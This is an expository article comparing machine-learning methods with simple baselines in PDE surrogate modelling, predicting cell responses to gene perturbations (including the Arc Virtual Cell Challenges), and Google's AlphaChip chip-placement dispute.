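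In the original example, even a surrogate that trained and ran instantly would need 1,000 queries to break even, one for each training case. In a 2022 review, *On the use of Artificial Neural Networks in Topology Optimisation*, Woldseth and colleagues similarly found that the break-even number for models that output a design directly was commonly equal to the number of training samples.

### Measured break-even points

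Huang and colleagues measured every term of the formula on a test problem, a fluid seeping through porous ground. They trained Fourier neural operators on up to 2,000 solutions and compared them with a multigrid-based solver, run on the coarsest grid that made it at least as accurate as the network. With 1,000 training solutions, the network broke even after about 30,000 queries on a 64 by 64 grid and about 900,000 on a 512 by 512 grid.

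The network's error depended mainly on the amount of training data and stayed between 0.6 and 0.8 percent on every grid. Classical solvers are slow on fine grids, but they could match that accuracy on a coarse one, while the network needed more computing time as the grid became finer. With 500 or fewer training solutions, a query on the finest grid took 9.5 milliseconds and a classical solve of the same accuracy took 8.9, so the network never saved time overall.

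Training made up about 97 percent of the initial computation in these tests, and a faster network usually trains faster too. A faster network can therefore help more than it did in the example with round numbers, where the training time stayed fixed. Huang and colleagues calculate that a network ten times as fast would cut the break-even number on the smallest grid about eightfold, to 3,800.

The study covers one equation in two dimensions. Huang and colleagues ran the classical solver on a single processor core and the network on a GPU, which favours the network. They did not tune the network. Tuning would have lowered its error but required more computation for training.

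They also worked through an application from the article that introduced the Fourier neural operator. Li and colleagues had used their network to infer a flow's starting state from measurements, which took 30,000 queries. The network was 440 times faster per query than their classical solver, so the queries took two and a half minutes instead of a little over 18 hours. But generating the data and training the network had taken about 12 hours, so the whole job was only about 1.5 times faster. Li and colleagues reported these times themselves.

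Even this gain depends on the baseline. If the network were only seven times faster here, as in McGreivy and Hakim's re-test, 30,000 classical solves would take less than 20 minutes, far less than the 12 hours needed to prepare the network.

For OAT, generating the data took 168 days of GPU time and training took another 16. Yang and Wang estimate that a user would have to produce up to 5.3 million designs on the 256 by 256 grid to save that much time. This is an upper limit because they stopped the classical code at 150 rounds even when it had not matched OAT, which understates OAT's savings. The estimate also treats time on two different types of GPU as equal. Generating the data for OAT3D took 51,800 GPU-hours. On the same assumption, a user would need about 4.7 million designs, at a saving of 40 seconds each, to recover that time, before counting any training.

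Heyrani Nobari and colleagues had published their own estimate for OAT, 2.32 million uses, and conceded that the computation required "seems hard to justify". They defend it by arguing that many processors can generate the data in parallel, so the whole computation took less than a month, and that once the model exists, people without large computers can use it. Parallel processing shortens the wait but does not reduce the amount of computing. The second argument is stronger, because someone who downloads the finished model does not have to generate data or train a model.

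### When a surrogate pays

A surrogate is worth building when its users have very many similar cases to solve and can accept its accuracy. Searching through designs and inferring unknown causes from measurements can both require tens of thousands of solves. For a single case, or a few hundred, using the classical method almost always takes less work than building a surrogate.

How much existing data save depends on their share of the initial cost. For OAT, the data accounted for about 91 percent of that cost, so another team could train a rival model on the published dataset for a small fraction of the total. In the porous-ground study, free data would have saved only 3 percent.

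It also helps if each classical solve is slow. When Huang and colleagues re-ran the network built around Green's functions, one test was a small heat-flow problem that a classical solver finished in 4.35 milliseconds. Training the network took almost seven hours, long enough for 5.7 million classical solves. Each query then took 28 milliseconds, including input preparation, so no number of queries could make up for the training time.

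The formula measures computing time, which is not always what a user cares about. A designer trying out ideas interactively may value an answer in half a second even if the method saves no computing time overall, provided the answer is reliable enough to guide the next attempt.

Users with many cases to solve also have a classical alternative, the reduced-order model. It solves some cases in advance, then approximates each new solution as a combination of a few basic patterns. When a few patterns are enough, it is fast, and its error can have a guaranteed limit. On the porous-ground problem, it would have needed between 125 and 335 patterns to match the network, and could have been at most about 20 times faster than the full solver. The network has a real advantage over the reduced-order model on this problem for anyone with enough cases to justify training it.

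## Predicting how cells respond to gene changes: simple averages and disputed metrics

Cell biology has no standard method for calculating how a cell responds when one of its genes is turned down, comparable to the classical methods that specialists in fluid flow and structural design have improved over decades. Researchers therefore have to choose another baseline for testing new models. In 2025, several groups used one of the simplest, the average of previously measured responses, and found that large neural networks did no better. Other researchers reply that the usual metrics make an average look better than it is.

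### Thousands of outputs from one gene change

When a gene is active, the cell copies it into RNA, and a sequencing machine can count the RNA copies from each gene in a single cell. The counts for all the genes, up to about 20,000, make up the cell's expression profile. Researchers usually take logarithms of the counts, so that a doubling is the same size of change for a rare RNA as for a common one. Biologists can turn a particular gene down or up, a change they call a perturbation, using CRISPR, a technique for targeting a chosen stretch of DNA. In a Perturb-seq experiment, they perturb different genes in different cells and record each cell's profile.

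Turning one gene down can alter the activity of many others. A perturbation model predicts the average gene activity of cells after a genetic change, or perturbation, that was absent from its training data. Experiments alone cannot cover every combination of genes, since 20,000 genes form about 200 million pairs. With a reliable model, researchers could simulate thousands of perturbations and test only the most promising ones in the laboratory.

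Several of the newer models are foundation models, large networks that developers first train on the profiles of millions of cells and then adapt to particular tasks. In the first stage, most of them learn to fill in hidden gene values. Developers hope that the networks will learn how genes regulate one another and can then predict the effects of perturbations from few examples.

### A sum that seven networks could not beat

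In *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines* (2025), Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders tested seven deep-learning models. The developers of two foundation models, scGPT and scFoundation, had claimed that their models could predict the effects of perturbations. Three other foundation models, scBERT, Geneformer and UCE, were designed for other purposes, so the researchers added a linear step to convert their output into gene expression. The remaining two, GEARS and CPA, are neural networks for perturbation data, not foundation models.

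Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues first tested the models on pairs of genes. The data came from a published experiment that increased the activity of 100 single genes and 124 pairs in K562, a line of leukaemia cells. They trained each model on all 100 single-gene changes and 62 of the pairs, then had it predict the effects of changing the other 62 pairs. They repeated this with five random splits of the pairs.

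They used two baselines. The "no change" baseline always predicts the profile of unperturbed control cells. The additive baseline adds up the effects of the two single perturbations:

predicted profile = y(A) + y(B) − y(control)

Here y(A) and y(B) are the average profiles after perturbing each gene alone. If a third gene has a value of 2 in control cells, 3 after perturbing A and 2.5 after perturbing B, the prediction for the pair is 3 + 2.5 − 2 = 3.5. Neither baseline uses any data on pairs.

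The main metric was the straight-line (Euclidean) distance between the predicted and measured profiles of the 1,000 most active genes. All seven models had a substantially larger error than the additive baseline. The overall result was the same for other selections of genes and for a correlation-based metric.

Biologists are mostly interested in pairs of gene changes whose combined effect differs from the sum of their separate effects, because the difference means the two genes interact. The additive baseline cannot find these interactions, so the networks could have improved on it here. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues found 5,035 interactions among 124,000 combinations of a pair and a measured gene, about 4 percent. None of the networks picked them out better than the "no change" baseline. The networks rarely predicted that changing two genes together would have more than the sum of their separate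 effects, and those predictions were seldom right. For most measured genes, scGPT, UCE and scBERT made the same prediction whichever pair was changed.

### Genes that the models had never seen perturbed

The second test was on single genes missing from the training data. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues used three datasets in which biologists had turned genes down. Two came from Replogle and colleagues, one in K562 cells and one in RPE1 cells, a retinal line. The third, from Adamson and colleagues, was also in K562 cells.

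An additive baseline is impossible here, because nobody has measured the gene's effect. The simplest alternative is the mean baseline, which averages the profiles of all the training perturbations and predicts that average for every new gene. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues also built a linear model:

predicted profiles = G × W × Pᵀ + b

The term b is the mean baseline. G describes each measured gene with ten numbers that summarise how its activity varies across the training data, and P describes each perturbed gene in the same way. W is a ten-by-ten table of weights that the researchers fit to the training data by minimising the squared error. The model therefore predicts similar effects for perturbed genes with similar descriptions.

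None of the deep-learning models consistently beat either the mean or the linear model. This test left out CPA, which was not designed for unseen genes, and scFoundation, which needed gene measurements that these datasets lacked.

The method that consistently beat all the others was the same linear model with descriptions of the perturbed genes taken from a perturbation experiment in another dataset, in most cases on a different cell line. When the researchers instead gave the linear model the gene descriptions that scGPT and scFoundation had learned from millions of unperturbed cells, it beat the mean but did not consistently beat the plain linear model. For this task, perturbation data were evidently more useful than a much larger collection of data on unperturbed cells.

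Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues took some care not to disadvantage the networks. They asked the developers of every model to review their code. CPA's developers sent a correction, but CPA did worse with it, so the published results use the original code. For UCE and scBERT, the researchers supplied the true measured values of the perturbed genes, which may have leaked information that helped these models. However, they limited training to three days, which allowed scFoundation only five passes through the data. They also used only four datasets, all from laboratory cell lines, though the developers of GEARS, scGPT and scFoundation had chosen these datasets for their own papers.

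Those papers had included baselines, but some were easy to beat. One was CPA, which they used even for unseen genes. Another was the scGPT paper's linear model, which appears to have predicted no change for any unseen gene. The average response is a much stronger baseline than "no change" because most perturbations in a dataset change the cells, often in similar ways.

Wong, Hill and Moccia (2025), researchers at the drug company Pfizer, independently reached a similar result in *Simple controls exceed best deep learning algorithms*. They trained GEARS and scGPT ten times each on three datasets and scored each model by the correlation between predicted and measured changes from the control cells. The mean baseline scored 0.07 higher than GEARS and 0.10 higher than scGPT. When they counted only the 20 genes that changed most, the differences were not statistically significant.

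Wong and colleagues also found that a popular version of the Adamson dataset, which the GEARS developers had prepared, mislabelled many perturbed cells as controls. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues had used this version as the smallest of their three single-gene datasets, so the error cannot account for their results on the other two.

### How the same prediction for every gene can score well

The average response is the same for every gene, so a biologist cannot use it to decide which gene to perturb. Viñas Torné, Wiatrak and colleagues (2025), in *Systema*, investigated why it still scores so well. They compared GEARS, scGPT and CPA with simple averages on ten datasets, using the same kind of correlation as Wong and colleagues. The average scored highest on all ten datasets for unseen single genes.

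Their explanation is that perturbed cells often differ from control cells in the same way, whichever gene was changed. In the RPE1 data, 46 percent of perturbed cells were in the phase before a cell copies its DNA, compared with 25 percent of controls. Many different perturbations damage the chromosomes of these cells, which then stop dividing. In other experiments, biologists had chosen genes with related functions, so similar responses were to be expected. A prediction that contains only this shared difference will correlate well with the result of almost any perturbation in such a dataset.

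Viñas Torné and colleagues measured the shared shift by comparing the direction of each response with that of the average response. Their measure is 1 when the directions match and 0 when they are unrelated. It averaged 0.76 in the Adamson data but only 0.32 in Replogle's K562 data. Across the ten datasets, this average correlated with GEARS's score at 0.95 and with scGPT's at 0.91. A network's score therefore depended largely on how similar the responses in a dataset were.

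An invented experiment with four measured genes shows how this affects a comparison. Relative to control cells, perturbing gene A changes the four by 5, 3, −4 and −4, and perturbing gene B changes them by 3, 5, −4 and −4. The average response in the training data is 4, 4, −4 and −4. For gene A, a network predicts 7, 1, −4 and −4. It correctly predicts that the first measured gene responds more than the second, but exaggerates the difference.

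| Score for perturbation A | Average response | Network |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation of changes from control | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| Straight-line distance from the measured response (lower is better) | 1.41 | 2.83 |
| Correlation after subtracting the average response | None, because nothing is left | 1.00 |

The average does better on the first two scores. But a biologist who wants to raise the first gene's expression would need the network's predictions to know to perturb A rather than B. The critics of the common metrics are therefore right that a network's predictions can contain useful information and still score worse than an average.

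The example also shows a weakness in the third score. Correlation ignores size, so the network would still get 1.00 if it exaggerated the difference a hundredfold. Rescaling would also have fixed the network's poor result on distance. Its prediction deviates from the average by 3 and −3, and the true deviation is 1 and −1, so cutting the deviations to a third would make the prediction exact. Developers can estimate such a factor from training data that they set aside. If a network's deviations from the average point even roughly in the right direction, shrinking them by the right amount will bring its squared error below that of the average. A network that still does worse than the average on distance after this adjustment probably contains little information about individual genes.

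### Scores without the shared shift

Viñas Torné and colleagues proposed a metric like the third one in the table. It measures changes from the average of all perturbed cells instead of from the control cells. On this metric, all methods scored low on unseen single genes, and scGPT scored highest by a small margin. On pairs in which neither gene had appeared in training, only GEARS and scGPT had non-negative scores.

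They also checked whether each prediction was closer to the correct measured response than to the responses to other perturbations. On average, the networks barely did better than the average response. But scGPT was noticeably better on genes with basic functions, such as genes for the machinery that makes proteins. It could also partly separate perturbations that make chromosomes unstable from those that don't, with an AUC of 0.73. This is some evidence that pretraining on millions of cells helps, though only for broad groups of genes.

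Viñas Torné and colleagues acknowledge that the new metric ignores the strength of a response, works poorly for weak perturbations and depends on which average serves as the reference. They also found that the shared shift does not inflate error-based metrics the way it inflates correlations. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues used an error-based metric for their main result, so the shared shift alone cannot explain that result.

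*VCBench* (Mao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared six prediction models and three simple baselines on data from seven studies, and the rankings also changed with the choice of metric. The complex models did not consistently beat the simple ones on broad trends, and none of the methods was good at finding the genes that a perturbation affects most. In one test on blood donors whom the models had not seen, all nine methods had correlations above 0.9, but only about a third of the 50 genes that each method predicted would change most were among the 50 that actually did.

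In a test on new drugs, CPA and one of the baselines predicted the direction of change correctly for about 81 percent of the clearly affected genes, but the predicted changes were less than 30 percent of the real size. Another baseline got the overall size nearly right but predicted the direction correctly only 49 percent of the time, no better than chance. Ranking these methods by direction would therefore give the opposite order from ranking them by size.

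Even the best-known critic of the networks considers it an open question whether they outperform simple baselines. In *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data*, Ahlmann-Eltze, Barkmann and colleagues (2026) cite many benchmarks in which foundation models failed to do so, along with three more recent ones that looked for metrics on which the models do better. They write that "the jury is still out" and recommend choosing metrics according to what the predictions are for. Predictions used to rank candidate genes must differ correctly from one another, and those used to replace an experiment must also get the sizes of the effects right.

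The strongest result for a network so far comes from *Predicting Transcriptional Responses to Diverse Perturbations with CellGemma* (Wang, Mahmoudieh and colleagues, December 2026), which describes a Google DeepMind model that learned from more than 564 million cell profiles. The developers trained it to predict how each response differs from the average, so that it would not use its capacity on the shift that responses share. In their comparison across 32 held-out settings, CellGemma recovered 49 percent of the achievable signal, compared with 33 percent for the average response and 31 percent for the best earlier model of similar breadth.

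These numbers support both sides of the dispute, because a network can beat the average by a wide margin, but the earlier broad models did not, even on a metric scaled to what is achievable. Wang and colleagues also used CellGemma to choose drug compounds that might make thyroid cancer cells easier targets for engineered immune cells. Some of the compounds worked in the laboratory, though their effects varied between cell lines. This kind of test avoids much of the argument over metrics because it measures the outcome the user wants.

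### The first Virtual Cell Challenge

In 2025 the Arc Institute, a biomedical research organisation, began an annual contest to test such models' predictions against answers that only the organiser holds. According to the institute's *Arc's Virtual Cell Initiative*, CASP, a contest in predicting protein structures, inspired it. This format, known as the common task framework, prevented developers from choosing a dataset that suited their model.

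For its 2025 Virtual Cell Challenge, the Arc Institute reduced the activity of 300 genes in human embryonic stem cells and measured about 300,000 cells. It released the results for some of the genes and asked entrants to predict the results for the others. Arc's *Virtual Cell Challenge 2025 Wrap-Up* reports that more than 1,200 teams submitted results and more than 300 made a final entry.

Arc combined three scores. The mean absolute error was the average gap between predicted and measured expression over all genes. The differential expression score measured how well a team identified the genes whose expression rose or fell. The perturbation discrimination score measured whether each prediction was closer to the correct response than to the responses to other perturbations. Predicting the average response for every perturbation does badly on this last score, because the predictions are all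 the same.

Almost all the models did worse than the baseline on mean absolute error. Arc had expected that predicting the average would be hard to beat, because much of the variation in single-cell counts is unpredictable noise. But the scoring rules also gave teams no reason to keep this error small once they did worse than the baseline. According to gmdbioinformatics in *Arc Virtual Cell Challenge part 2*, such teams got zero for this part of the score, however large their error.

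### How exaggeration raised a score

The discrimination score measured closeness by adding up the absolute differences across all genes. Suppose only two genes are measured. The true response to perturbation A is 4 and −4, and the true response to perturbation B is 1 and 1. A team predicts 1 and −1 for A. Both signs are right, but the changes are too small. The total difference is 3 + 3 = 6 from A and 0 + 2 = 2 from B, so the prediction is closer to the wrong response.

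Now the team multiplies its prediction by ten, to 10 and −10. The difference from A becomes 6 + 6 = 12, and the difference from B becomes 9 + 11 = 20. The prediction is now closer to A, the right response, than to B, although the team has added no information.

The reason is simple algebra. When a predicted change is larger than the true one, the difference between them is the size of the prediction minus the true change, with the true change counted as negative if it has the opposite sign. Summed over all genes, this gives

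difference = total size of the prediction − sum of (sign of predicted change × true change)

The first term is the same for every response in the comparison, so the ranking depends only on the second term. That term is largest for the response whose strong changes have the predicted signs. A sufficiently exaggerated prediction is effectively scored only on its signs.

Exaggeration should have lowered the team's accuracy score. The baseline is the average of the two true responses (2.5 for the first gene and −1.5 for the second), which misses A by 2 per gene. The original prediction misses by 3 per gene and the exaggerated one by 6, so both are worse than the baseline and score zero.

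Other tricks had less to do with biology. The contest compared each team's predicted cells with control cells that the team also submitted. *Virtual Cell Challenge Shenanigans*, by claudiachu99, describes teams that submitted the controls as raw counts and the perturbed cells as logarithms. A count of 50 becomes about 3.9 on the logarithmic scale, so every active gene seems to have changed enormously. This mismatch raised both the discrimination and differential expression scores. According to gmdbioinformatics, random data transformed in such ways sometimes scored higher than the best models.

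Arc did not consider the effect of scale on the discrimination score a bug, because that score mainly measures patterns. It argued that teams still had to capture real biology to do well on differential expression. That is probably true of the leading entries, which Arc describes in some detail, but the trick with raw counts shows that teams could manipulate the differential expression score too.

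The winners openly designed their models around the scores. The second-placed entrant noted that discrimination carried about twice the weight of differential expression and planned its approach accordingly. The third-placed team multiplied its predictions by a factor chosen to raise the discrimination score. The first-placed team, from the company BioMap, combined a pretrained network with simple statistics, such as each gene's average expression and how often it changes in the training data. It had found that purely AI-based approaches did not consistently outperform statistical baselines on the other two scores.

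Small models also did well. Turbine's *How did we get a regression model to the top* (2025) describes a simple method from 1970 that led the leaderboard for a while and finished 15th. The 14th-place team used a model that trained in minutes. Team member pablormier complained in *14th place in the Arc Virtual Cell Challenge* of a lack of robust and biologically meaningful metrics.

Arc thought it unfair to change the rules during the contest, so it added a separate prize. It ranked the 50 best final entries on seven metrics, the original three plus four more. A team from Altos Labs won with the best average rank. Turbine's *Correcting Cell Count Bias Improves Perturbation Effect Estimates and Virtual Cell Models* (2026) reports that Turbine's regression model came third, so its success did not depend on the original three scores.

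### The 2026 challenge: new cell lines and no training set

Entrants in the 2025 contest had training data on other perturbations in the same cells. For the second contest, Arc measured responses in six cell lines from different tissues and released none of them for training. Arc Institute's *The 2026 Virtual Cell Challenge* explains that many cells of medical interest are difficult or impossible to perturb, so a useful model has to predict their responses using data from cells that are easier to work with.

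Teams received the profiles of unperturbed cells from each line and a list of genes to turn down. They could train on any other data, including their own. Arc used three of the lines for a public ranking from August 2026 and kept the other three for the final test in the autumn. Arc combined six metrics because a narrow set had encouraged teams to optimise for the scores instead of the biology.

Arc announced the results in November. A laboratory at Illumina, a maker of sequencing machines, won (Illumina, 2026) with a score of 0.4399, according to DeepTech深科技's *Arc虚拟细胞大赛出结果了，前七名都用真实实验找答案* (2026), a Chinese news report. FlowState, a team of two independent researchers, came second with 0.3348, and the biotechnology company Xaira came third with 0.3263. The next four teams were close behind.

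The top five all started from measured responses to the same gene changes in other cells and adjusted them to the new cell line. They could do this because public experiments in K562 cells already covered 277 of the 300 test genes, and experiments in two other lines covered 298. Xaira had a foundation model trained on more than 37 million cells, but it combined the model's output with measured responses and corrected the result statistically. FlowState, which used no pretrained model, collected 222 public datasets from 128 studies and put a lot of work into making them comparable.

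This is close to the linear model, supplied with perturbation data from elsewhere, that beat every other method in the benchmark by Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues. *A Neural-Network-Free Calibration Matches or Beats Deep Single-Cell Perturbation Response Models* (Sun, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for a related task, predicting how an unseen cell type or species responds to a known treatment. Its formula averages the responses of other cell types, gives more weight to similar ones and adjusts the size of the predicted response. On four datasets, it did significantly better than scGen, a standard deep model, on eight of nine metrics.

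Illumina's lead of 0.105 was more than five times the gap between second and seventh place. Its team used the company's atlas of perturbed cells from more than 200 cell lines, and the head of the atlas project credited the data as well as the algorithm. No other team had those data, so the result does not show how well the algorithm would perform without them.

According to DeepTech深科技, Arc's own analysis found two faults shared by the leading models. First, they predicted responses that were too similar across cell lines. When biologists turn down the same gene in different lines, the measured responses have a similarity of about 0.55, but the responses predicted by the ten best models on the public ranking had a similarity between 0.77 and 0.89. The models had learned what cells have in common but little of what makes each type different. David Burke, an adviser to Arc, said that the models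 do not yet add much beyond a direct measurement in another cell line.

The other fault was that the models predicted too many changes. A typical perturbation in the public test significantly altered 22 to 44 genes. Illumina's winning model predicted about 500, and Xaira's between 122 and 136. Even if Illumina's list included every real change, more than nine in ten of its predictions would be wrong.

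The models did worst on a brain tumour cell line in which the median perturbation altered 102 genes, compared with 25 and 32 in the other two final lines. Across 638 teams, scores on the public and final lines agreed well, but the order among the top 20 was much less stable. Some score differences near the top had little to do with predicting responses. Two entries with identical average predictions could differ by 0.004, twice the gap between third and fourth place, because of how they generated individual cells around the average.

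## Placing components on computer chips: a result tested on private data

In a long dispute over chip design, one company held both the training data and the test data, unlike in the Virtual Cell Challenge, where an outside organiser held the test answers. *A graph placement methodology for fast chip design* (Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues, *Nature*, 2021) reported that a learned method developed at Google, later named AlphaChip, could arrange the parts of a chip in under six hours, about as well as human experts or better. Outside researchers cannot repeat the original test, but they have since tried the method on public circuits, where older methods mostly did better.

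### The task and the method

A chip consists of dozens of blocks, such as a memory controller. Each block in Google's test had up to a few hundred macros (large components such as memory arrays) and millions of standard cells (tiny logic gates). In macro placement, an engineer chooses positions for the macros. Commercial software then fits the standard cells around them and routes the wires.

A bad placement makes the wires long, which uses more power and delays signals, or forces too many wires through one area, which engineers call congestion. Designers also check whether signals arrive on time. The amount by which a signal misses its deadline is its negative slack, and designers look at both the worst negative slack in the block and the total.

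AlphaChip uses reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error from a score. A neural network places the macros one at a time on a grid, largest first. A simple procedure that treats wires as springs then positions the standard cells in clusters, and the network receives its score:

reward = −(wire length + 0.01 × congestion + 0.01 × density)

The bracketed sum is a proxy cost, a quick estimate of how good the finished layout will be. It is used because the network needs tens of thousands of attempts, and the commercial software can take up to 72 hours to evaluate a single placement. The proxy has no term for timing, although shorter wires tend to improve timing.

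Researchers can also train the network on other blocks before using it on a new one, which is called pre-training. Mirhoseini and colleagues pre-trained it for 48 hours on 20 blocks from TPUs, Google's own processors for artificial intelligence. They then tested it on five other TPU blocks, running it for up to six hours on each.

### What Google claimed and what it released

The paper's abstract describes the layouts as "superior or comparable to those produced by humans in all key metrics". On the five test blocks, AlphaChip's wires ranged from 6 percent shorter to 0.3 percent longer than the human designers'. Its worst negative slack was smaller on all five, but its total negative slack was larger on three.

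Mirhoseini and colleagues also compared AlphaChip with RePlAce, an academic program that moves all the components at once, as if they were electric charges pushing each other apart. RePlAce produced shorter wires on three of the five blocks, but the team judged its layouts for three blocks unusable because of timing or congestion problems.

The remaining baseline was simulated annealing, a method from the 1980s. It makes random changes to a layout and keeps those that improve the layout's score. It also accepts some that worsen the score, but less often as the run goes on. Its wires were 14.4 percent longer on average than AlphaChip's, and its congestion was 24.1 percent higher. These were proxy figures, and the paper gives no final chip measurements for annealing.

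Google's researchers ran AlphaChip, RePlAce and annealing themselves, and Google's chip designers supplied the measurements of their own layouts. The paper gives almost no details of the test blocks, for confidentiality reasons. According to the paper, the code would be available on reasonable request, and Google began publishing it in January 2022.

| Item | Available to outsiders |
|---|---|
| Code for the reinforcement learning | Since January 2022 |
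| Programs that place the standard cells and calculate the proxy cost | Only in compiled form |
| Code for the annealing baseline | No |
| Network pre-trained on 20 TPU blocks | Since 2024 |
| The 20 training blocks and five test blocks | No |
| Ariane, an open-source processor used in some experiments | Yes |

Google's researchers call AlphaChip fully open source, but their critics say that neither the code nor the data is fully available. An outsider can run the method on a new circuit but cannot repeat the comparison on the five blocks.

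### A rebuilt experiment

The first outside assessment was *Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (2023), by Cheng, Kahng and colleagues at the University of California San Diego (UCSD). They worked out what Google's two compiled programs did and rewrote them in open code. They also wrote their own annealing program from the description in an unpublished paper by a second Google team. Google engineers answered their questions from April 2022 onwards.

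TILOS's public project log, *Our Progress*, records how closely the team tried to follow Google's set-up. For example, they reserved about 20 percent of the wiring space for the power supply, in line with Google's guidance.

The rebuilding also showed that the released code differs from the paper. In the paper, the network's map of the circuit includes indirect connections, with weaker links between more distant components, but the code includes only direct connections.

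Cheng and colleagues tested three open-source processor designs in two manufacturing technologies. A commercial tool from Cadence gave the best layouts, followed by annealing and then AlphaChip. The researchers trained AlphaChip from scratch on each circuit because Google had not released a pre-trained network. According to Google's own instructions, training from scratch gave results comparable to or better than the paper's. Cheng and Kahng had some stake in the comparison because they had helped write RePlAce, though RePlAce did not perform best.

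### Markov's criticisms

In *Reevaluating Google's Reinforcement Learning for IC Macro Placement*, Markov (2024) drew on the UCSD assessment and the second Google team's paper to argue that AlphaChip had not improved on existing methods. He also co-wrote that paper, according to Google's researchers, so his review does not count as independent support for it.

Markov objected that five blocks are too few for measurements as noisy as timing. On two circuits in the 2023 assessment, total negative slack varied between runs by more than half its average. He argued that because the proxy cost ignores timing, an apparent improvement in timing could easily be chance.

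He also criticised the claim of six hours per block because it left out pre-training. Mirhoseini and colleagues count one GPU as ten ordinary processors. At that rate, pre-training took 19,200 processor-hours, ten times as much as placing one block. Reusing the network spreads this computation over more blocks, but a user with only a few blocks would notice it.

Markov considered the baselines weak. The second Google team added two kinds of move to annealing and started it from a better layout, and it then typically beat AlphaChip in less time. Mirhoseini and colleagues had also run RePlAce on clusters of standard cells, although its developers designed it to place millions of cells individually. Mirhoseini and colleagues reported that clustering had improved RePlAce's results.

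Critics also faulted the paper for omitting a step. Before AlphaChip placed any macros, Google's software used positions from a commercial tool to group the standard cells. In the 2023 assessment, using these positions improved key measurements by 7 to 10 percent.

Markov also suspected data leakage. A follow-up study at Google had found that pre-training on earlier versions of the same circuit improved the layouts somewhat. Markov read the study as showing that pre-training on a variety of TPU blocks only saved time. If some of the 20 training blocks closely resembled the test blocks, the results would be weak evidence of how well the method works on unfamiliar circuits. Such overlap would not necessarily be leakage, because a company revising its own chip has the earlier versions. Markov had no direct evidence of overlap, and outsiders cannot check for it without the blocks.

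### Google's reply

In *That Chip Has Sailed*, Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean (2024) replied that the UCSD team had not run the method described in *Nature*. They objected mainly that the team had skipped pre-training, which they compared to testing a Go program that had never seen a game of Go. On Ariane, a network without pre-training had needed 48 hours to approach the quality that a pre-trained one reached in six.

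They also objected that the UCSD team had used less computing power, with 26 processes to generate practice layouts and eight GPUs to train the network, compared with 512 and 16 in the *Nature* paper. They thought the team had also stopped training too early. Training curves were available for four circuits, and none had levelled off.

The UCSD circuits used 45- and 12-nanometre technologies, while Google's blocks used ones below 7 nanometres. Wires become congested at lower densities in the newer technologies, so the proxy cost may need different weights for older circuits. Goldie and colleagues added that they could not check the 45-nanometre results because the UCSD team had not given them the necessary circuit files, despite more than ten requests.

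They considered it unfair to compare AlphaChip with commercial software released years later. In May 2020, they had run a blind study on 20 TPU blocks. The engineer responsible for each block ranked the layouts without knowing which method had produced them, and seven experts reviewed the rankings. AlphaChip beat one leading commercial tool by 13 to 4, with three ties, and another by 15 to 1, with four ties. Licence terms prevented Google from publishing the full comparison.

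Goldie and colleagues denied any leakage. They reported that another team at Google had reproduced the *Nature* results before the code's release. On a newer TPU block, leaving out the commercial tool's positions did not affect the quality of the layout. They also reported that a committee at Google had found that the second team's experiments did not support its conclusions, and that AlphaChip, run with their own scripts, had produced better results than that team's annealing.

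Finally, they pointed to Google's production chips, which used 10 AlphaChip layouts in one TPU generation, 15 in the next and 25 in the one after that, and seven in Axion processors. Google DeepMind's *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design* (2024) reports that in all three TPU generations, these layouts had shorter wires on average than layouts by Google's human designers. It also reports that the chip company MediaTek extended the method for its most advanced chips.

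Markov suggested that Google might be using an inferior method on blocks that do not limit a chip's speed. Goldie and colleagues called this absurd, arguing that the efficiency of TPUs matters far more to Google than a research paper. Their argument is a good reason to believe that the layouts met the chip team's requirements, but it does not show that annealing or a commercial tool would have done worse.

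### A second assessment, with pre-training

In December 2025, a peer-reviewed journal accepted the UCSD team's reply, *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*. This time Cheng and colleagues started from the network that Google had pre-trained and released. They also trained for twice the recommended length and used 256 processes to generate practice layouts.

They tested three open-source designs, Ariane (133 macros), BlackParrot (220) and MemPool Group (324), each in an open 45-nanometre technology, a commercial 12-nanometre one and an academic 7-nanometre one. Experts at IBM Research, ETH Zurich and UCSD supplied the human layouts. The annealing program now ran 80 searches in parallel and regularly replaced the worse layouts with copies of the best eight.

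Annealing achieved a lower proxy cost than the pre-trained AlphaChip in six of the nine cases and produced shorter wires in seven. AlphaChip had less total negative slack than annealing in most cases. Cadence's tool produced the shortest wires in eight cases. The table shows two designs in the 7-nanometre technology after commercial software had completed the layouts.

| Method | Ariane: wire length (m) | Ariane: total negative slack (ns) | BlackParrot: wire length (m) | BlackParrot: total negative slack (ns) | BlackParrot: placement time (hours) |
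|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaChip, pre-trained | 1.01 | 105 | 8.88 | 1,449 | 58.3 |
| Simulated annealing | 0.89 | 141 | 7.27 | 425 | 9.8 |
| RePlAce | 0.92 | 124 | 6.72 | 590 | 0.2 |
| Cadence's tool | 0.84 | 146 | 6.10 | 240 | 0.7 |
| Human experts | 1.18 | 82 | 6.52 | 357 | Under 12 |

AlphaChip took the longest although it had eight GPUs and hundreds of processor threads, while annealing had 80 threads and no GPU.

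The timing figures for Ariane are unreliable because they vary widely between runs. When Cheng and colleagues trained AlphaChip from scratch nine times on this circuit, the total negative slack ranged from 60 to 355 nanoseconds. Over ten annealing runs it ranged from 37 to 141 nanoseconds, and the table happens to show the worst of these. The difference in wire length is more reliable, since every annealing run produced shorter wires than any of the nine AlphaChip runs.

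The proxy cost was also a poor guide to the finished layout. On BlackParrot, AlphaChip had a lower (better) proxy cost than the human experts, 0.91 against 1.19, yet the human layout had shorter wires and less negative slack. Across 30 AlphaChip layouts of Ariane, proxy cost had a rank correlation of 0.40 with final wire length but only 0.09 with total negative slack. Optimising this proxy better would therefore not reliably improve a chip's timing.

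### Which objections the new tests answered

The new tests largely resolve the objection about pre-training. Google's pre-trained network usually did better than one trained from scratch, but not well enough to change the overall result. On Ariane, it was not noticeably faster. It was most useful on a 532-macro circuit made of four copies of Google's version of Ariane, where training from scratch failed. Even there, annealing produced wires 12 percent shorter than the pre-trained network did, in about a twentieth of the time.

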